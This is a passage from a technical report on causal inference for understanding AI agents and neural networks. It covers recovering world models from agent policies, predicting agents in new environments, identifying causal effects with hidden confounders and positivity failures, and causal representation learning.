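An optimal agent switches at r = 6, so the observer can infer that P lies between about 0.28 and 0.33. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can therefore choose either alternative at r = 5 and r = 6, but not at r = 4 or r = 7, so the observer can infer roughly where P lies even from an agent that fails often.

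For goals of depth up to n, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.09 at depth 101 and 0.009 at depth 10,001, so making the goals a hundred times longer divides the bound by ten. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent's model may contain almost no information about that transition.

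Agents that pursue only immediate results reveal much less. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve right after its first action. They prove that one can infer from its policy only that each transition probability lies between 0 and 1.

An experiment also tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random actions, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. Average competence was enough for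 the algorithm to work in this small environment, but the experiment does not show how it would perform in a large one.

The recovered model predicts the result of each action, but it contains less causal information than the one Richens and Everitt recover. If each state consists of two variables, X and Y, the transition probabilities generally do not determine whether X affects Y or Y affects X within a time step. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing the direction of the effect, and needs to know it only when somebody intervenes on one of the variables. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment.

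### Random choices and partly hidden states

The algorithm in the 2025 paper assumes an agent that sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Random choices hide only some of the information. As long as the failure rate is below 0.5, the observer can find the value of r at which the agent's preferred alternative changes, and the error still falls as 1/√n. At 0.5 this method fails, because the agent can toss a coin between the two alternatives every time and still achieve at least half the highest possible success rate.

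The extension to partly hidden states covers even an environment in which every state looks the same to the agent. Moving at random will eventually bring such an agent back to s, and because the goals have no time limit, this works as well as navigating there. Only the agent's first choice, between the two alternatives, matters, and making it well requires knowing roughly what P is. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if slow success scores less than fast success.

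The result also requires goals to refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying environment at all. This limits how far the theorem applies to systems whose training rewards depend on observations.

Cifuentes also shows that the observer can use simpler goals than those in the original proof, which combine a huge number of alternative sequences. If the agent is deterministic and its failure rate is below 0.5, comparing two sequences at a time is enough, and the error falls faster, as log n / n.

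### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer may have seen an agent in only one environment and want to know what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what the observer can conclude. It assumes that the agent maximises its expected utility according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the observed environment. The observer has data on the agent's decisions, the outcomes and the utility, but no access to the agent's model.

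Their example is an AI system that recommends treatment 0 or treatment 1. Blood pressure, Z, is either good (1) or not (0), and 40% of patients have Z = 1. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for all of them.

Nothing changes for the 40% who would have had Z = 1 anyway. For the other 60%, the data contain no outcomes with Z = 1, so either treatment might help anywhere from none to all of them. Among the new patients, treatment 1 could therefore have a success rate anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and treatment 0 a rate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the original data equally well. In the first, the success rates with Z set to 1 are 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, so an agent with this model would recommend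 treatment 1. In the second, the rates are 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0, so the agent would recommend treatment 0. The observer cannot tell which model the agent has.

Sometimes the ranges don't overlap. When the outcome Y is 0 or 1 and the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision d\* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Y = 1, Z = 1) > P_d\*(Y = 1, Z = 1) + 1 − P_d\*(Z = 1)

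Here P_d is the probability under decision d in the original environment. The left-hand side is the worst that d can do after the change, and the right-hand side is the best that d\* can do. In the example, the inequality fails because 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6. But suppose 80% of patients already had Z = 1, and treatment 1 worked for 90% of them and treatment 0 for 50%. The worst case for treatment 1 would be 0.72 and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.60, so the observer could be sure the agent would not recommend treatment 0.

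When the inequality fails for every alternative d, there is always a model that fits the data and makes d\* optimal, so no analysis of the same data could rule d\* out. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and Everitt, which assumes that the observer also knows what the agent chooses when Z is set to 1. Their theorem shows how to derive a causal model from a complete record of how the agent adapts, but it still requires that record. Checking that an agent's regret is low under every change also requires knowing how well an ideal agent would do under every change.

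### Goals, beliefs and rationality

Richens and colleagues relate their result to two older problems, planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning uses a world model and a goal to produce a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a world model and a policy to infer the goal. Their algorithm uses a policy and a goal to infer the world model.

As Levine notes, an observer who knows only an agent's policy cannot recover both its goal and its model without further assumptions, because many pairings of the two are compatible with the same behaviour. Suppose an agent treats ordinary patients with drug A, although susceptible infections make up only 47% of cases and drug B is therefore better. The agent may overestimate susceptibility at 60%, or it may have the right figure but value the outcome of drug B at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

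Experiments can narrow the possibilities if the observer assumes the agent is rational. Suppose the experimenter sets R to 1 with a known probability α and otherwise to 0. The agent no longer needs its own estimate of susceptibility, and the α at which it switches drugs equals the value it places on drug B. An agent with the wrong estimate switches at 0.5, while one that undervalues drug B switches at 0.4. This works only if the agent accepts the stated probability, cares only about the variables in the experiment, and maximises its expected score.

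The last of these conditions is the hardest to do without. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot determine both what an agent's goals are and how rationally it pursues them. One agent might aim to cure patients and always choose the better drug. Another might aim to keep patients ill and always choose the worst option by its own standard. A third might have no goal and follow a fixed rule that happens to produce the same choices. All three choose alike in every environment, so no experiment on the environment can tell them apart. An observer who assumes the wrong goal can also infer the wrong model. For example, if drug B were worth 0.4 to an agent that switched at α = 0.375, the chance of susceptibility in its model would be 0.64 rather than 0.8.

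Richens and colleagues avoid much of this problem by assuming that the agent succeeds at a known goal, since people can measure that success, and by trying to recover the environment's true dynamics. They also offer a version for recovering the agent's own model, which may be wrong. This version assumes that the agent has such a model and acts nearly optimally according to it. The same algorithm then recovers the model with the same error bound, but the result no longer proves that the agent has a model.

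### From the policy to the network

Richens and Everitt write that an agent with low regret under all these changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They mean specifically that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to the model, so any causal question that can be answered from the model can also be answered from the complete policy. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Levine points out that the 2024 theorem does not establish how the agent represents the causal model internally, or whether it does.

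The two-drug example shows why the internal question remains open. The experimenter can leave each variable, H and R, alone, set it to 0, set it to 1 or flip it, which makes 16 combinations. In each combination, drug A has a fixed average advantage over drug B. The advantage is 0.3 when H is set to 1 and R is left alone, and −0.5 whenever R is set to 0. An agent could consist of a single unit with 16 inputs, one for the probability of each combination, with each input weighted by drug A's advantage in that combination. The unit adds up the weighted inputs, and the agent chooses drug A if the total is positive.

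This agent makes the optimal choice for every mixture of interventions, so its policy is enough to infer that H causes R and with what probabilities. But the only variable it computes is the total, and it has no internal variable for the strain or for susceptibility. A second agent might store the figures 40%, 80% and 25% and calculate the expected score from them step by step. The two agents make identical choices, so an outside observer cannot tell them apart, as with the networks that had equal outputs and different interiors, but someone who could change their internal values could. Changing the stored 80% in the second agent alters the advantage it calculates for drug A in six of the 16 combinations, those where strain 1 can occur and the experimenter has not fixed R. Producing the same alteration in the single-unit agent requires changing six weights together.

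The single-unit agent would not scale, because with 20 binary variables instead of two it would need 4²⁰ weights, about 1.1 trillion. A much smaller network that still made good choices would have to exploit regularities in the environment, and one obvious way is to store a single quantity for each causal link and reuse it. This is a good reason to look for such quantities in capable networks, but it depends on assumptions about network size and what training tends to find. The theorems don't make those assumptions, and they don't rule out other compact solutions.

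Richens and colleagues also argue that the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, since the policy is a function of the activations. This is true of the activations over all possible inputs taken together, but the activations from a single run need not contain the model. In the single-unit agent, one run produces one number, and the causal model can be recovered only by comparing many runs or reading the weights.

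The investigator also supplies the variables of the extracted model. The agent in the two-drug example receives descriptions of interventions on H and R, so the extracted model is expressed in H and R, whatever variables the network uses internally. Levine asks whose variables such a model uses, and mentions work on natural latents as a first attempt to determine when the hidden variables of two equally predictive models must be translatable into each other.

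Richens and Everitt's evidence about a network's own variables comes from an experiment on a different kind of system, a network with a language model's architecture that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations and overwrote it. The network's predictions changed to match the new board, even for positions outside its training data. The experiment required access to the activations, which none of these theorems assumes.

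## Theorems on networks of which only some variables are recorded

An investigator who can read a network's activations may still record only some of them. Suppose they record two units, A and B, over many runs, but not an earlier unit, U, and change nothing inside the network. Assume for now that each unit also receives random noise, as variables do in most of causal inference. The table describes two linear models with normally distributed, zero-mean variables.

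| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| U | variance 1 | variance 1 |
| A | U + noise of variance 1 | U + noise of variance 1 |
| B | 0.5A + noise of variance 1.5 | U + noise of variance 1 |
| Variance of A | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of A and B | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | variance of U = 1 |
| Variance of B | 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Effect on B of raising A by 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Variances and covariances determine a normal distribution with mean zero, so the two models produce recordings with the same distribution, and recording more runs cannot distinguish them. In both models, B averages 1 in the runs where A happens to be 2. An intervention that sets A to 2 can distinguish them, because B still averages 1 in the first model but averages 0 in the second, where A and B were related only through U.

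Many other models fit the same recordings. With U and A as above, B could equal bA + (1 − 2b)U plus noise of variance 1 + 2b − 2b², for any b between about −0.37 and 1.37. The recordings therefore don't determine even the sign of A's effect on B. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the general formula for the error. The slope of B on A equals the true effect plus an error due to the confounder U. This error is the product of U's effect on A, U's direct effect on B and the variance of U, divided by the variance of A. In the second model, the slope is therefore 0 + (1 × 1 × 1)/2 = 0.5.

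Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, studied causal models that are built from neural networks and can represent any structural causal model with discrete variables. They proved that for almost every system with discrete variables, some of these neural models match the recordings perfectly but predict the wrong effects of interventions. A more powerful method of analysis would not fix this, so the investigator needs further assumptions, usually a causal graph.

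### Adjustment formulas

If the investigator had recorded U, they could compare runs with the same value of U and then average over its values:

P(B | do(A = a)) = Σᵤ P(B | A = a, U = u) P(U = u)

Among runs with the same U, B rises by 0.5 for each unit of A in the first model and doesn't change with A in the second. Comparing runs with the same U in this way is called back-door adjustment. A back-door path is a route between A and B that begins with an arrow into A, here A ← U → B. The adjustment works with any recorded variables that block all such paths and are not effects of A. For example, if U affected B only through a recorded unit W, adjusting for W would be enough.

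Front-door adjustment can work when the confounder is unrecorded. It requires a recorded mediator M that carries the whole effect of A on B, and U must not affect M except through A. Take the model

A = U + noise

M = 2A + noise

B = 0.5M + U + noise

where U and each noise term have variance 1. The true effect of A on B is 2 × 0.5 = 1, but the slope of B on A is 1.5 because of U. The investigator can avoid this error in two steps. M rises by 2 for each unit of A, and nothing confounds that relationship. Among runs with the same A, M varies only through its own noise, so the rise of 0.5 in B for each unit of M is also free of confounding. Multiplying the two gives the correct answer.

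Skip connections, which bypass one or more layers, make this method fail. Suppose B also receives 3A directly. The two steps still give 2 and 0.5, so the formula still returns 1, although the true effect is now 4. A skip connection from U to M would make the second step itself give a wrong value, because M and B would then share a cause that A does not account for.

Transformers normally have both kinds of bypass because of their residual connections. If the investigator chose the entire running total at a later layer as M, it would capture everything that A contributes, but it would also contain U's output, so U would affect M directly.

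*Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) describes the back-door and front-door criteria as sound but incomplete. Their formulas are correct where they apply, but recordings also determine some effects that neither formula covers. The ID algorithm, which Shpitser and Pearl published in 2006, covers all of them. It starts from a causal graph in which each hidden variable is a common cause of two recorded ones, and a standard procedure converts other graphs to this form. The algorithm groups recorded variables that hidden causes connect, then tries to build the effect from pieces that the recordings determine. It either returns a formula or fails. Failure means that two models with the same graph would produce the same recordings but have different effects. The algorithm fails when A affects B and they also have a hidden common cause, which is the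 correct result given the two linear models.

### Discovery with hidden confounders

These formulas require the graph. Causal discovery methods try to find it by testing which variables are independent of each other, either overall or among cases with the same values of other variables. The standard PC algorithm assumes that no common cause is hidden. If one is hidden, the algorithm's search for neighbouring variables may give wrong results, as *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) allows for hidden common causes.

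FCI returns a partial ancestral graph, which marks both ends of every link. On a link between A and B, an arrowhead at B means that B does not cause A, directly or indirectly. A tail at A means that A does cause B, and a circle at A means that the independences do not determine whether A causes B. When only A and B are recorded, FCI returns a link with a circle at each end for both linear models.

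More variables can settle the matter. Add a recorded input X₁ that feeds only A and another, X₂, that feeds only B, with the two varying independently. There are three cases:

- If A and B are related only through U, X₁ is independent of B and X₂ is independent of A. FCI then puts an arrowhead at both ends of the link between A and B, which means that neither causes the other and they have a hidden common cause.
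- If A affects B and there is no confounder, X₁ is associated with B, but not among runs with the same A. An investigator who knows that X₁ is an input can conclude that A affects B.
- If A affects B and U confounds them, X₁ remains associated with B even among runs with the same A, because in those runs a high X₁ implies a low U. FCI adds a link between X₁ and B although no direct connection exists, and it leaves open whether A affects B at all.

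FCI doesn't estimate effect sizes or reconstruct the hidden variables and the links between them. Ni points out that a method can detect evidence of confounding without identifying the confounders. Zhang proved in 2008 that a set of orientation rules for FCI recovers everything that independences determine about the marks, so a better search wouldn't remove the circles. Other features of the data, such as the shape of non-normal noise, can sometimes help, but using them requires further assumptions.

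### When units never vary apart

In a neural network, the investigator usually knows the order of the layers. If B comes after A, it cannot affect A, so the order already determines most of the causal directions that FCI is used to infer. The investigator still has to find out whether A affects B, and by how much.

The investigator can also choose the inputs, which makes their effects on the outputs easy to measure even if the inputs are correlated in the real world. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) treats a network as a structural causal model containing only its inputs and outputs. It assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that every combination of values has a positive probability. An investigator who chooses the inputs can make both assumptions true of the inputs, but this does not give every combination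 of hidden-unit values a positive probability.

In a network without noise, the complete input determines every unit, including A and the unrecorded units. Adjusting for the input therefore blocks every back-door path, which seems to remove confounding by unrecorded units, but it also leaves no runs with the same input and different values of A to compare.

The missing condition is positivity. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) defines it as the requirement that an action have a non-zero probability for every combination of confounding variables in the population. The paper distinguishes deterministic positivity, which fails when a combination of action and confounders is impossible, from stochastic positivity, which fails when a possible combination is absent from the data by chance. More data can fix a stochastic failure but not a deterministic one.

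The simplest case has one input x and two units, with A = x and B = x in every run. B may copy A, or it may read x through a skip connection. When x is 2, setting A to 5 changes B to 5 if B copies A and leaves it at 2 if B reads x. Back-door adjustment would need the value of B in runs where x is 2 and A is 5, but there are no such runs. The rule B = wA + (1 − w)x fits every recording for any w, so the effect of A on B could be any number, even though the investigator has recorded all three variables and can choose any x.

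Recording more variables can make this problem worse. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) notes that adjusting for more variables may improve control of confounding but make positivity harder to satisfy. In the extreme case of a noise-free network, adjusting for the whole input removes all confounding but also all variation in A.

*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) states a positivity condition that applies to any intervention. Events that never happen in the recordings must also never happen under the intervention. Activation patching violates this condition whenever it gives a unit a value its input would not produce. Recordings of ordinary runs therefore contain no direct evidence about the result of such a patch, and they would not reveal the backup components of language models, which take over when researchers disable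 another component.

The same difficulty affects larger networks. If a noise-free network computes B from the input and A, each input produces only one value of A, so recordings never show B for the same input with a different A. A rule that calculates B from the input alone will therefore always fit. Without further assumptions, recordings of a noise-free network cannot establish that one of its internal units affects another.

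### Assumptions that help

Knowing the form of the rules can help an investigator infer the effect of an intervention. Suppose A = max(0, x) and B = wA + vx, with w and v unknown. If B rises with slope 1 for negative x and slope 3 for positive x, then v = 1 and w = 2, so the investigator can infer that setting A to 0 when x = 2 would lower B from 6 to 2. The inference works because the skip connection vx is linear in x and A is not. It fails if an unrecorded unit also computes max(0, x) and feeds B, since that unit could account for any part of the change in slope.

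An input sometimes affects B only through A, as x₂ does when A = x₁ + x₂ and B = wA + vx₁. Changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed then works like an intervention on A, and w is the change in B divided by the change in A. This requires knowing that x₂ has no other route to B, including through unrecorded units, but in a densely connected network it usually has many.

Randomness in the right units can also help identify an effect. Suppose an unrecorded unit U affects both A and B and is an exact function of recorded inputs, while A also receives noise of its own. Runs with the same inputs then have the same U, so the investigator can adjust for the inputs instead of U. Chen and Darwiche prove more generally that knowing some variables are exact functions of their direct causes can make an otherwise unidentifiable effect identifiable, even if the functions are unknown, and can reduce the number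 of variables that need recording. They warn that such functions may violate the positivity conditions on which standard methods rely. In the example, if A were also an exact function of the inputs, it would not vary among runs with the same inputs, and the adjustment would fail.

### Independence without a missing connection

Discovery methods such as PC and FCI also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives an example of how exact functions break this assumption. X affects Y, Y affects Z, and Y is an exact function of X. Because X determines Y, Y and Z are independent among cases with the same X. X and Z are independent among cases with the same Y, because X affects Z only through Y. The PC algorithm therefore correctly removes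 the link between X and Z but wrongly removes the link between Y and Z, which leaves Z with no cause.

When A and B both equal x, any two of the three variables are independent given the third, so conditional independence tests justify deleting every link. Some researchers have adapted discovery methods to handle exact functions, but according to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), earlier methods of this kind recover only an equivalence class of graphs and do not allow for hidden confounders.

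Faithfulness can also fail when the effects of a direct and an indirect route cancel. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) considers a variable X that affects Z directly with strength c and through Y with strength ab. If ab + c = 0, X and Z are uncorrelated. In a network, the direct route would be a skip connection. The paper calls such cases very rare, which is reasonable if the strengths are random. But a network's weights are trained, and training could favour cancellation where one component corrects another.

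A third kind of failure occurs in the five-variable network from the beginning of the report, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the four input combinations are equally common, the output is 1 half the time whatever the value of X₁, and likewise for X₂. The output is therefore independent of each input taken alone, even though it depends on both. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists this pattern, known as XOR, as a way faithfulness fails, along with cancelling routes and exact functions.

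### What each type of intervention determines

An investigator who can set A without changing x can find out whether B copies A. Orujlu and colleagues prove what an investigator can learn from different interventions in a more general setting, where the connections can also vary. In their framework, each node has a context, such as the cell type of a neuron. Contexts influence which connections form and which rule each node follows, and the nodes then compute their values. The investigator may set a node's value, set its context before the connections form, or change the signal on one connection without changing its source or any other connection.

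Two of their results are negative. If the investigator can neither record nor set the contexts, setting values and changing signals on connections cannot reveal how contexts shape the connections and rules, because one can relabel the contexts and rewrite every rule to match without changing any observation.

The other negative result is that when the connections are unrecorded, the results of setting the nodes' values do not determine what would happen if the signal on a connection changed. The proof uses two nodes with values V₁ and V₂, each 0 or 1. A connection from the first to the second exists with some probability, and without it V₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

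| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the connection exists | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability that V₂ = 1 with a connection, for V₁ = 0 and V₁ = 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.3125 and 0.6875 |
| Probability that V₂ = 1 after setting V₁ to 0 and to 1 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| The same, if any existing connection makes V₂ equal V₁ | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.10 and 0.90 |

Someone who can only set V₁ cannot distinguish frequent weak connections from infrequent strong ones. Changing the signal on the connection distinguishes them.

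The positive results depend on what the investigator wants to know:

| Target | Sufficient interventions | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which connections exist in one particular network | Setting values in any combination, many times | The network stays the same, and each connection has a detectable effect under some setting of the other nodes |
| How contexts determine connections and rules across many networks | Setting contexts and setting values | The investigator can read contexts and values and work out the connections, and each possible connection sometimes forms and sometimes doesn't |
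| The signal that one connection carries | Setting values and replacing the signal with chosen constants | As for contexts, and different signals also produce distinguishable results; the answer is unique only up to recoding |

A trained network with fixed weights normally falls under the first row. To test for a connection from A to B, the investigator holds fixed all other nodes that come before B, changes A and checks whether B changes. Those other nodes include the unrecorded ones, so the investigator must be able to set units that they may not have identified.

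Setting only A shows its total effect but not the route that effect takes through the network. Changing the signal on a single connection can reveal the route, as it did for x(y + z) and xy + xz.

In the framework, connections form before the nodes compute their values, so it doesn't directly cover a transformer's attention, which sets the strength of connections between tokens from the current activations. Orujlu and colleagues suggest dividing the process into time steps to handle connections that depend on activity.

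### The retina simulation

Orujlu and colleagues tested these predictions in a detailed simulator of the human retina, where photoreceptors pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them on to ganglion cells. Cell type serves as the context. The experiments used only two randomly generated patches of retina, each 30 by 30 micrometres. Each trial lasted 200 milliseconds and included a flash of light.

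The first experiment compared a normal retina with an otherwise identical one in which ON and OFF bipolar cells, which respond to light in opposite ways, had exchanged labels and synaptic rules. The cell types were not recorded. The researchers compared the two retinas' firing rates both without intervention and with one photoreceptor held at each of four voltages from −60 to −30 millivolts. No test found a difference, and all p-values were 0.96 or higher. This is weak evidence of equality, since an insensitive test can also produce high p-values.

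A parallel experiment in a simulator of gene regulation included the missing check. The researchers swapped the hidden roles of two regulators, one that activates a gene and one that represses it, and the two versions were again indistinguishable. When the researchers could choose which regulator to set, the distributions differed by at least 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the second retina experiment, one model had no blocked synapses from photoreceptors to bipolar cells, and each synapse had a conductance of 0.00256 microsiemens. The other model had 40% of these synapses blocked and the rest strengthened to 0.00427 microsiemens, which kept the average input about the same. Holding one photoreceptor at a fixed voltage produced similar effects in both models, with an average difference of 0.044 on a standard measure of distance between distributions. Setting all unblocked synapses to the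 same test conductance produced a larger average difference of 0.131.

This fits the theorem about hidden connections, but the voltage intervention acted on a single cell and the conductance intervention on every unblocked synapse. Some of the gap may therefore come from the size of the interventions rather than their type. The paper reports no significance test for the gap. The contrast was much clearer in the gene simulation (0.016 against 1.28), which compared 10 regulatory sites of strength 0.12 with 6 of strength 0.20.

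The third experiment illustrated the positive theorem. Moving the simulated patch to different distances from the centre of the retina varied the number of cells between 289 and 350. The researchers then held all bipolar cells at voltages from −70 to −20 millivolts and measured the average voltage change in the ganglion cells, which went from −0.28 to +0.46 millivolts along an S-shaped curve. The curve describes the whole pathway between the two cell types, and Orujlu and colleagues do not claim that it gives the properties of individual synapses.

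Unlike the retina experiment, the gene simulation estimated how context determines the probability of a connection. A logistic curve fitted at seven settings of the context predicted the probability at five new settings with an average error of 0.005. The researchers generated the connections from a logistic curve and gave the fitting method direct samples of them, so the test did not include the harder task of inferring hidden connections from their effects.

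## Theorems on recovering the hidden variables themselves

A digital photograph of a lamp contains millions of pixel values. Each depends on the lamp's colour, its brightness and the position of the camera, but the file doesn't list these causes. Causal representation learning studies when such data determine the hidden causal variables and the links between them. Its theorems assume that x = g(z), where x is the recorded data, g is an unknown mixing function and z is a list of hidden variables. The same equation can describe a layer of a neural network if an investigator has recorded every activation but doesn't know which combinations of activations are the variables that matter.

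### Why one set of recordings is not enough

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The rotated variables u are also independent standard normal variables. Any recording x = g(z) can be written as a function of u, using a mixing function that undoes the rotation and then applies g. The two descriptions fit every possible recording equally well, but an intervention that changes only z₁ in the first description changes both u₁ and u₂ in the second.

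Variables that are not normal are easier to recover from a linear mixture. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent coin tosses with values 1 and −1. When u₁ is √2, both tosses must have been 1, so u₂ must be 0. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are therefore dependent, and an investigator looking for independent variables can reject them. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) is based on this idea. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates Comon's classical theorem that a linear mixture determines its independent sources, up to order and scale, if at most one of them is normal.

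However, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone does not determine the sources when the mixture is nonlinear. They used a construction that, according to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), Darmois had published in 1952. It replaces x₁ with y₁, the proportion of cases with a lower x₁, and x₂ with y₂, the proportion of cases with a lower x₂ among those with the same x₁. Both new variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they are independent because y₂ has the same distribution whatever x₁ is.

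For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, with x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. The hidden values (0.3, 0.2) give y₁ = 0.125 and y₂ = 0.4, while (0.2, 0.3) give y₁ = 0.125 and y₂ = 0.6. The recovered variables y₁ and y₂ are independent and have the right distribution, but y₁ depends only on the sum of z₁ and z₂, so it recovers neither hidden variable. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that starting from x₂ instead of x₁ yields another solution. Transforming x₁ before the first step yields infinitely many more.

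*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) applied this to machine learning. A representation is disentangled if changing one hidden factor, such as the position of an object in a picture, changes only one number in the representation. The paper proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations keep the factors' joint distribution the same but make every new factor depend on every old one. A representation that is disentangled for the old factors is therefore entangled for the new ones, and a method trained only on the pictures cannot tell the two sets of factors apart.

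They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six settings with 50 random starts on each of seven data sets. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. They left open the possibility that the task can be done in practice. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but someone has to assume what that structure is.

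Causal links between the hidden variables add a further ambiguity. Let V₁ = U₁ and V₂ = V₁ + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are independent noise. A recording of g(V₁, V₂) can also be written as a function of U₁ and U₂ by making the addition part of the mixing function. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, point out that any causal model can be rewritten this way, so a graph with no arrows always fits a single set of recordings.

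### Side information, paired samples and sparsity

A second set of recordings can rule out the rotation. Suppose z₁ has variance 4 in the new data and everything else is as before. Then u₁ and u₂ have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, while z₁ and z₂ still are. An investigator who assumes the hidden variables are independent in both data sets can therefore reject u₁ and u₂.

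The same principle applies to nonlinear mixtures, but they need more variation because they allow many more rival solutions than rotations. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) lists theorems that use an environment label, a time stamp or a class label as side information. These theorems require the hidden variables to be independent among cases with the same label.

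Another approach uses pairs of recordings from before and after a change. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each change is a perfect intervention on at most one hidden variable, which gives that variable a random new value independent of its causes. The noise in all the other variables stays the same. The investigator does not know which variable an intervention targets, but every variable must be the target in some of the pairs. The mixing function must be smooth, invertible and free of noise. Under these conditions the pairs determine the causal graph and the hidden variables, except for the order of the variables and the scale of each one, which may be stretched unevenly.

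The proof starts by counting dimensions. With n hidden variables, a pair of states has 2n coordinates. If only one variable, the target, receives a new value, n + 1 numbers describe the pair: the n original values and the new one. Pairs with the same target therefore lie on a surface of n + 1 dimensions, and each target has its own surface. A rival model that fits the data must have matching surfaces, so its targets correspond one to one with the real ones. In both models, the target's new value is also independent of the starting state, so each variable in the rival model can depend on only one real variable. The last step shows that the arrows match too.

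Such pairs are counterfactual data, which researchers can produce in a neural network by repeating a run with one internal change. However, the theorem requires changes to single hidden variables, and they do not yet know what those variables are.

Sparsity, the assumption that there are few links, does not require a second data set. Suppose x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂, which gives two links. Written with the rotated variables, x₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and x₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, which gives four links because each recorded variable depends on both hidden ones. Choosing the description with fewer links therefore selects z₁ and z₂. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses sparsity conditions of this kind to recover independent variables from nonlinear mixtures without side information.

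*Neuro-Causal Models*, by Aragam and Ravikumar, turns the idea into a counting procedure for hidden variables with a limited number of values. Suppose that one hidden binary variable affects X₁ and X₂, and another affects X₂ and X₃. Recordings of X₁ and of X₃ each form two clusters, and recordings of X₂ form four. Joint recordings of X₁ and X₃ also form four, so X₁ and X₃ must depend on different hidden variables, and X₂ must depend on both hidden variables. The cluster sizes then give the joint distribution of the hidden variables, to which ordinary causal discovery methods apply.

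To recover the hidden variables, Aragam and Ravikumar require every combination of hidden values to occur and the clusters to be distinguishable. For any two hidden variables, each must also affect at least one recorded variable that the other does not. If two hidden variables affected exactly the same recorded variables, a single variable with more values could replace them. Aragam and Ravikumar therefore also need a convention for how finely to divide the hidden variables, and they choose the finest division that meets their conditions.

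### How an intervention exposes its target

In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) study hidden variables that affect one another linearly and are observed through a linear mixture. They prove that one perfect intervention on each hidden variable, together with data recorded without intervention, is enough to recover everything except the variables' order and units.

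A system with two hidden variables shows how this works. Let

Z₁ = E₁

Z₂ = Z₁ + E₂

x₁ = Z₁ + Z₂

x₂ = Z₁ + 2Z₂

where the noise terms E₁ and E₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The investigator sees only x₁ and x₂. Solving the equations gives E₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and E₂ = 2x₂ − 3x₁, but the investigator does not know this yet.

What they can calculate is the covariance matrix of the recordings and its inverse, Θ, called the precision matrix. The expression xᵀΘx equals the sum of the squared noise terms, each divided by its variance:

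xᵀΘx = (2x₁ − x₂)² + (2x₂ − 3x₁)² = 13x₁² − 16x₁x₂ + 5x₂²

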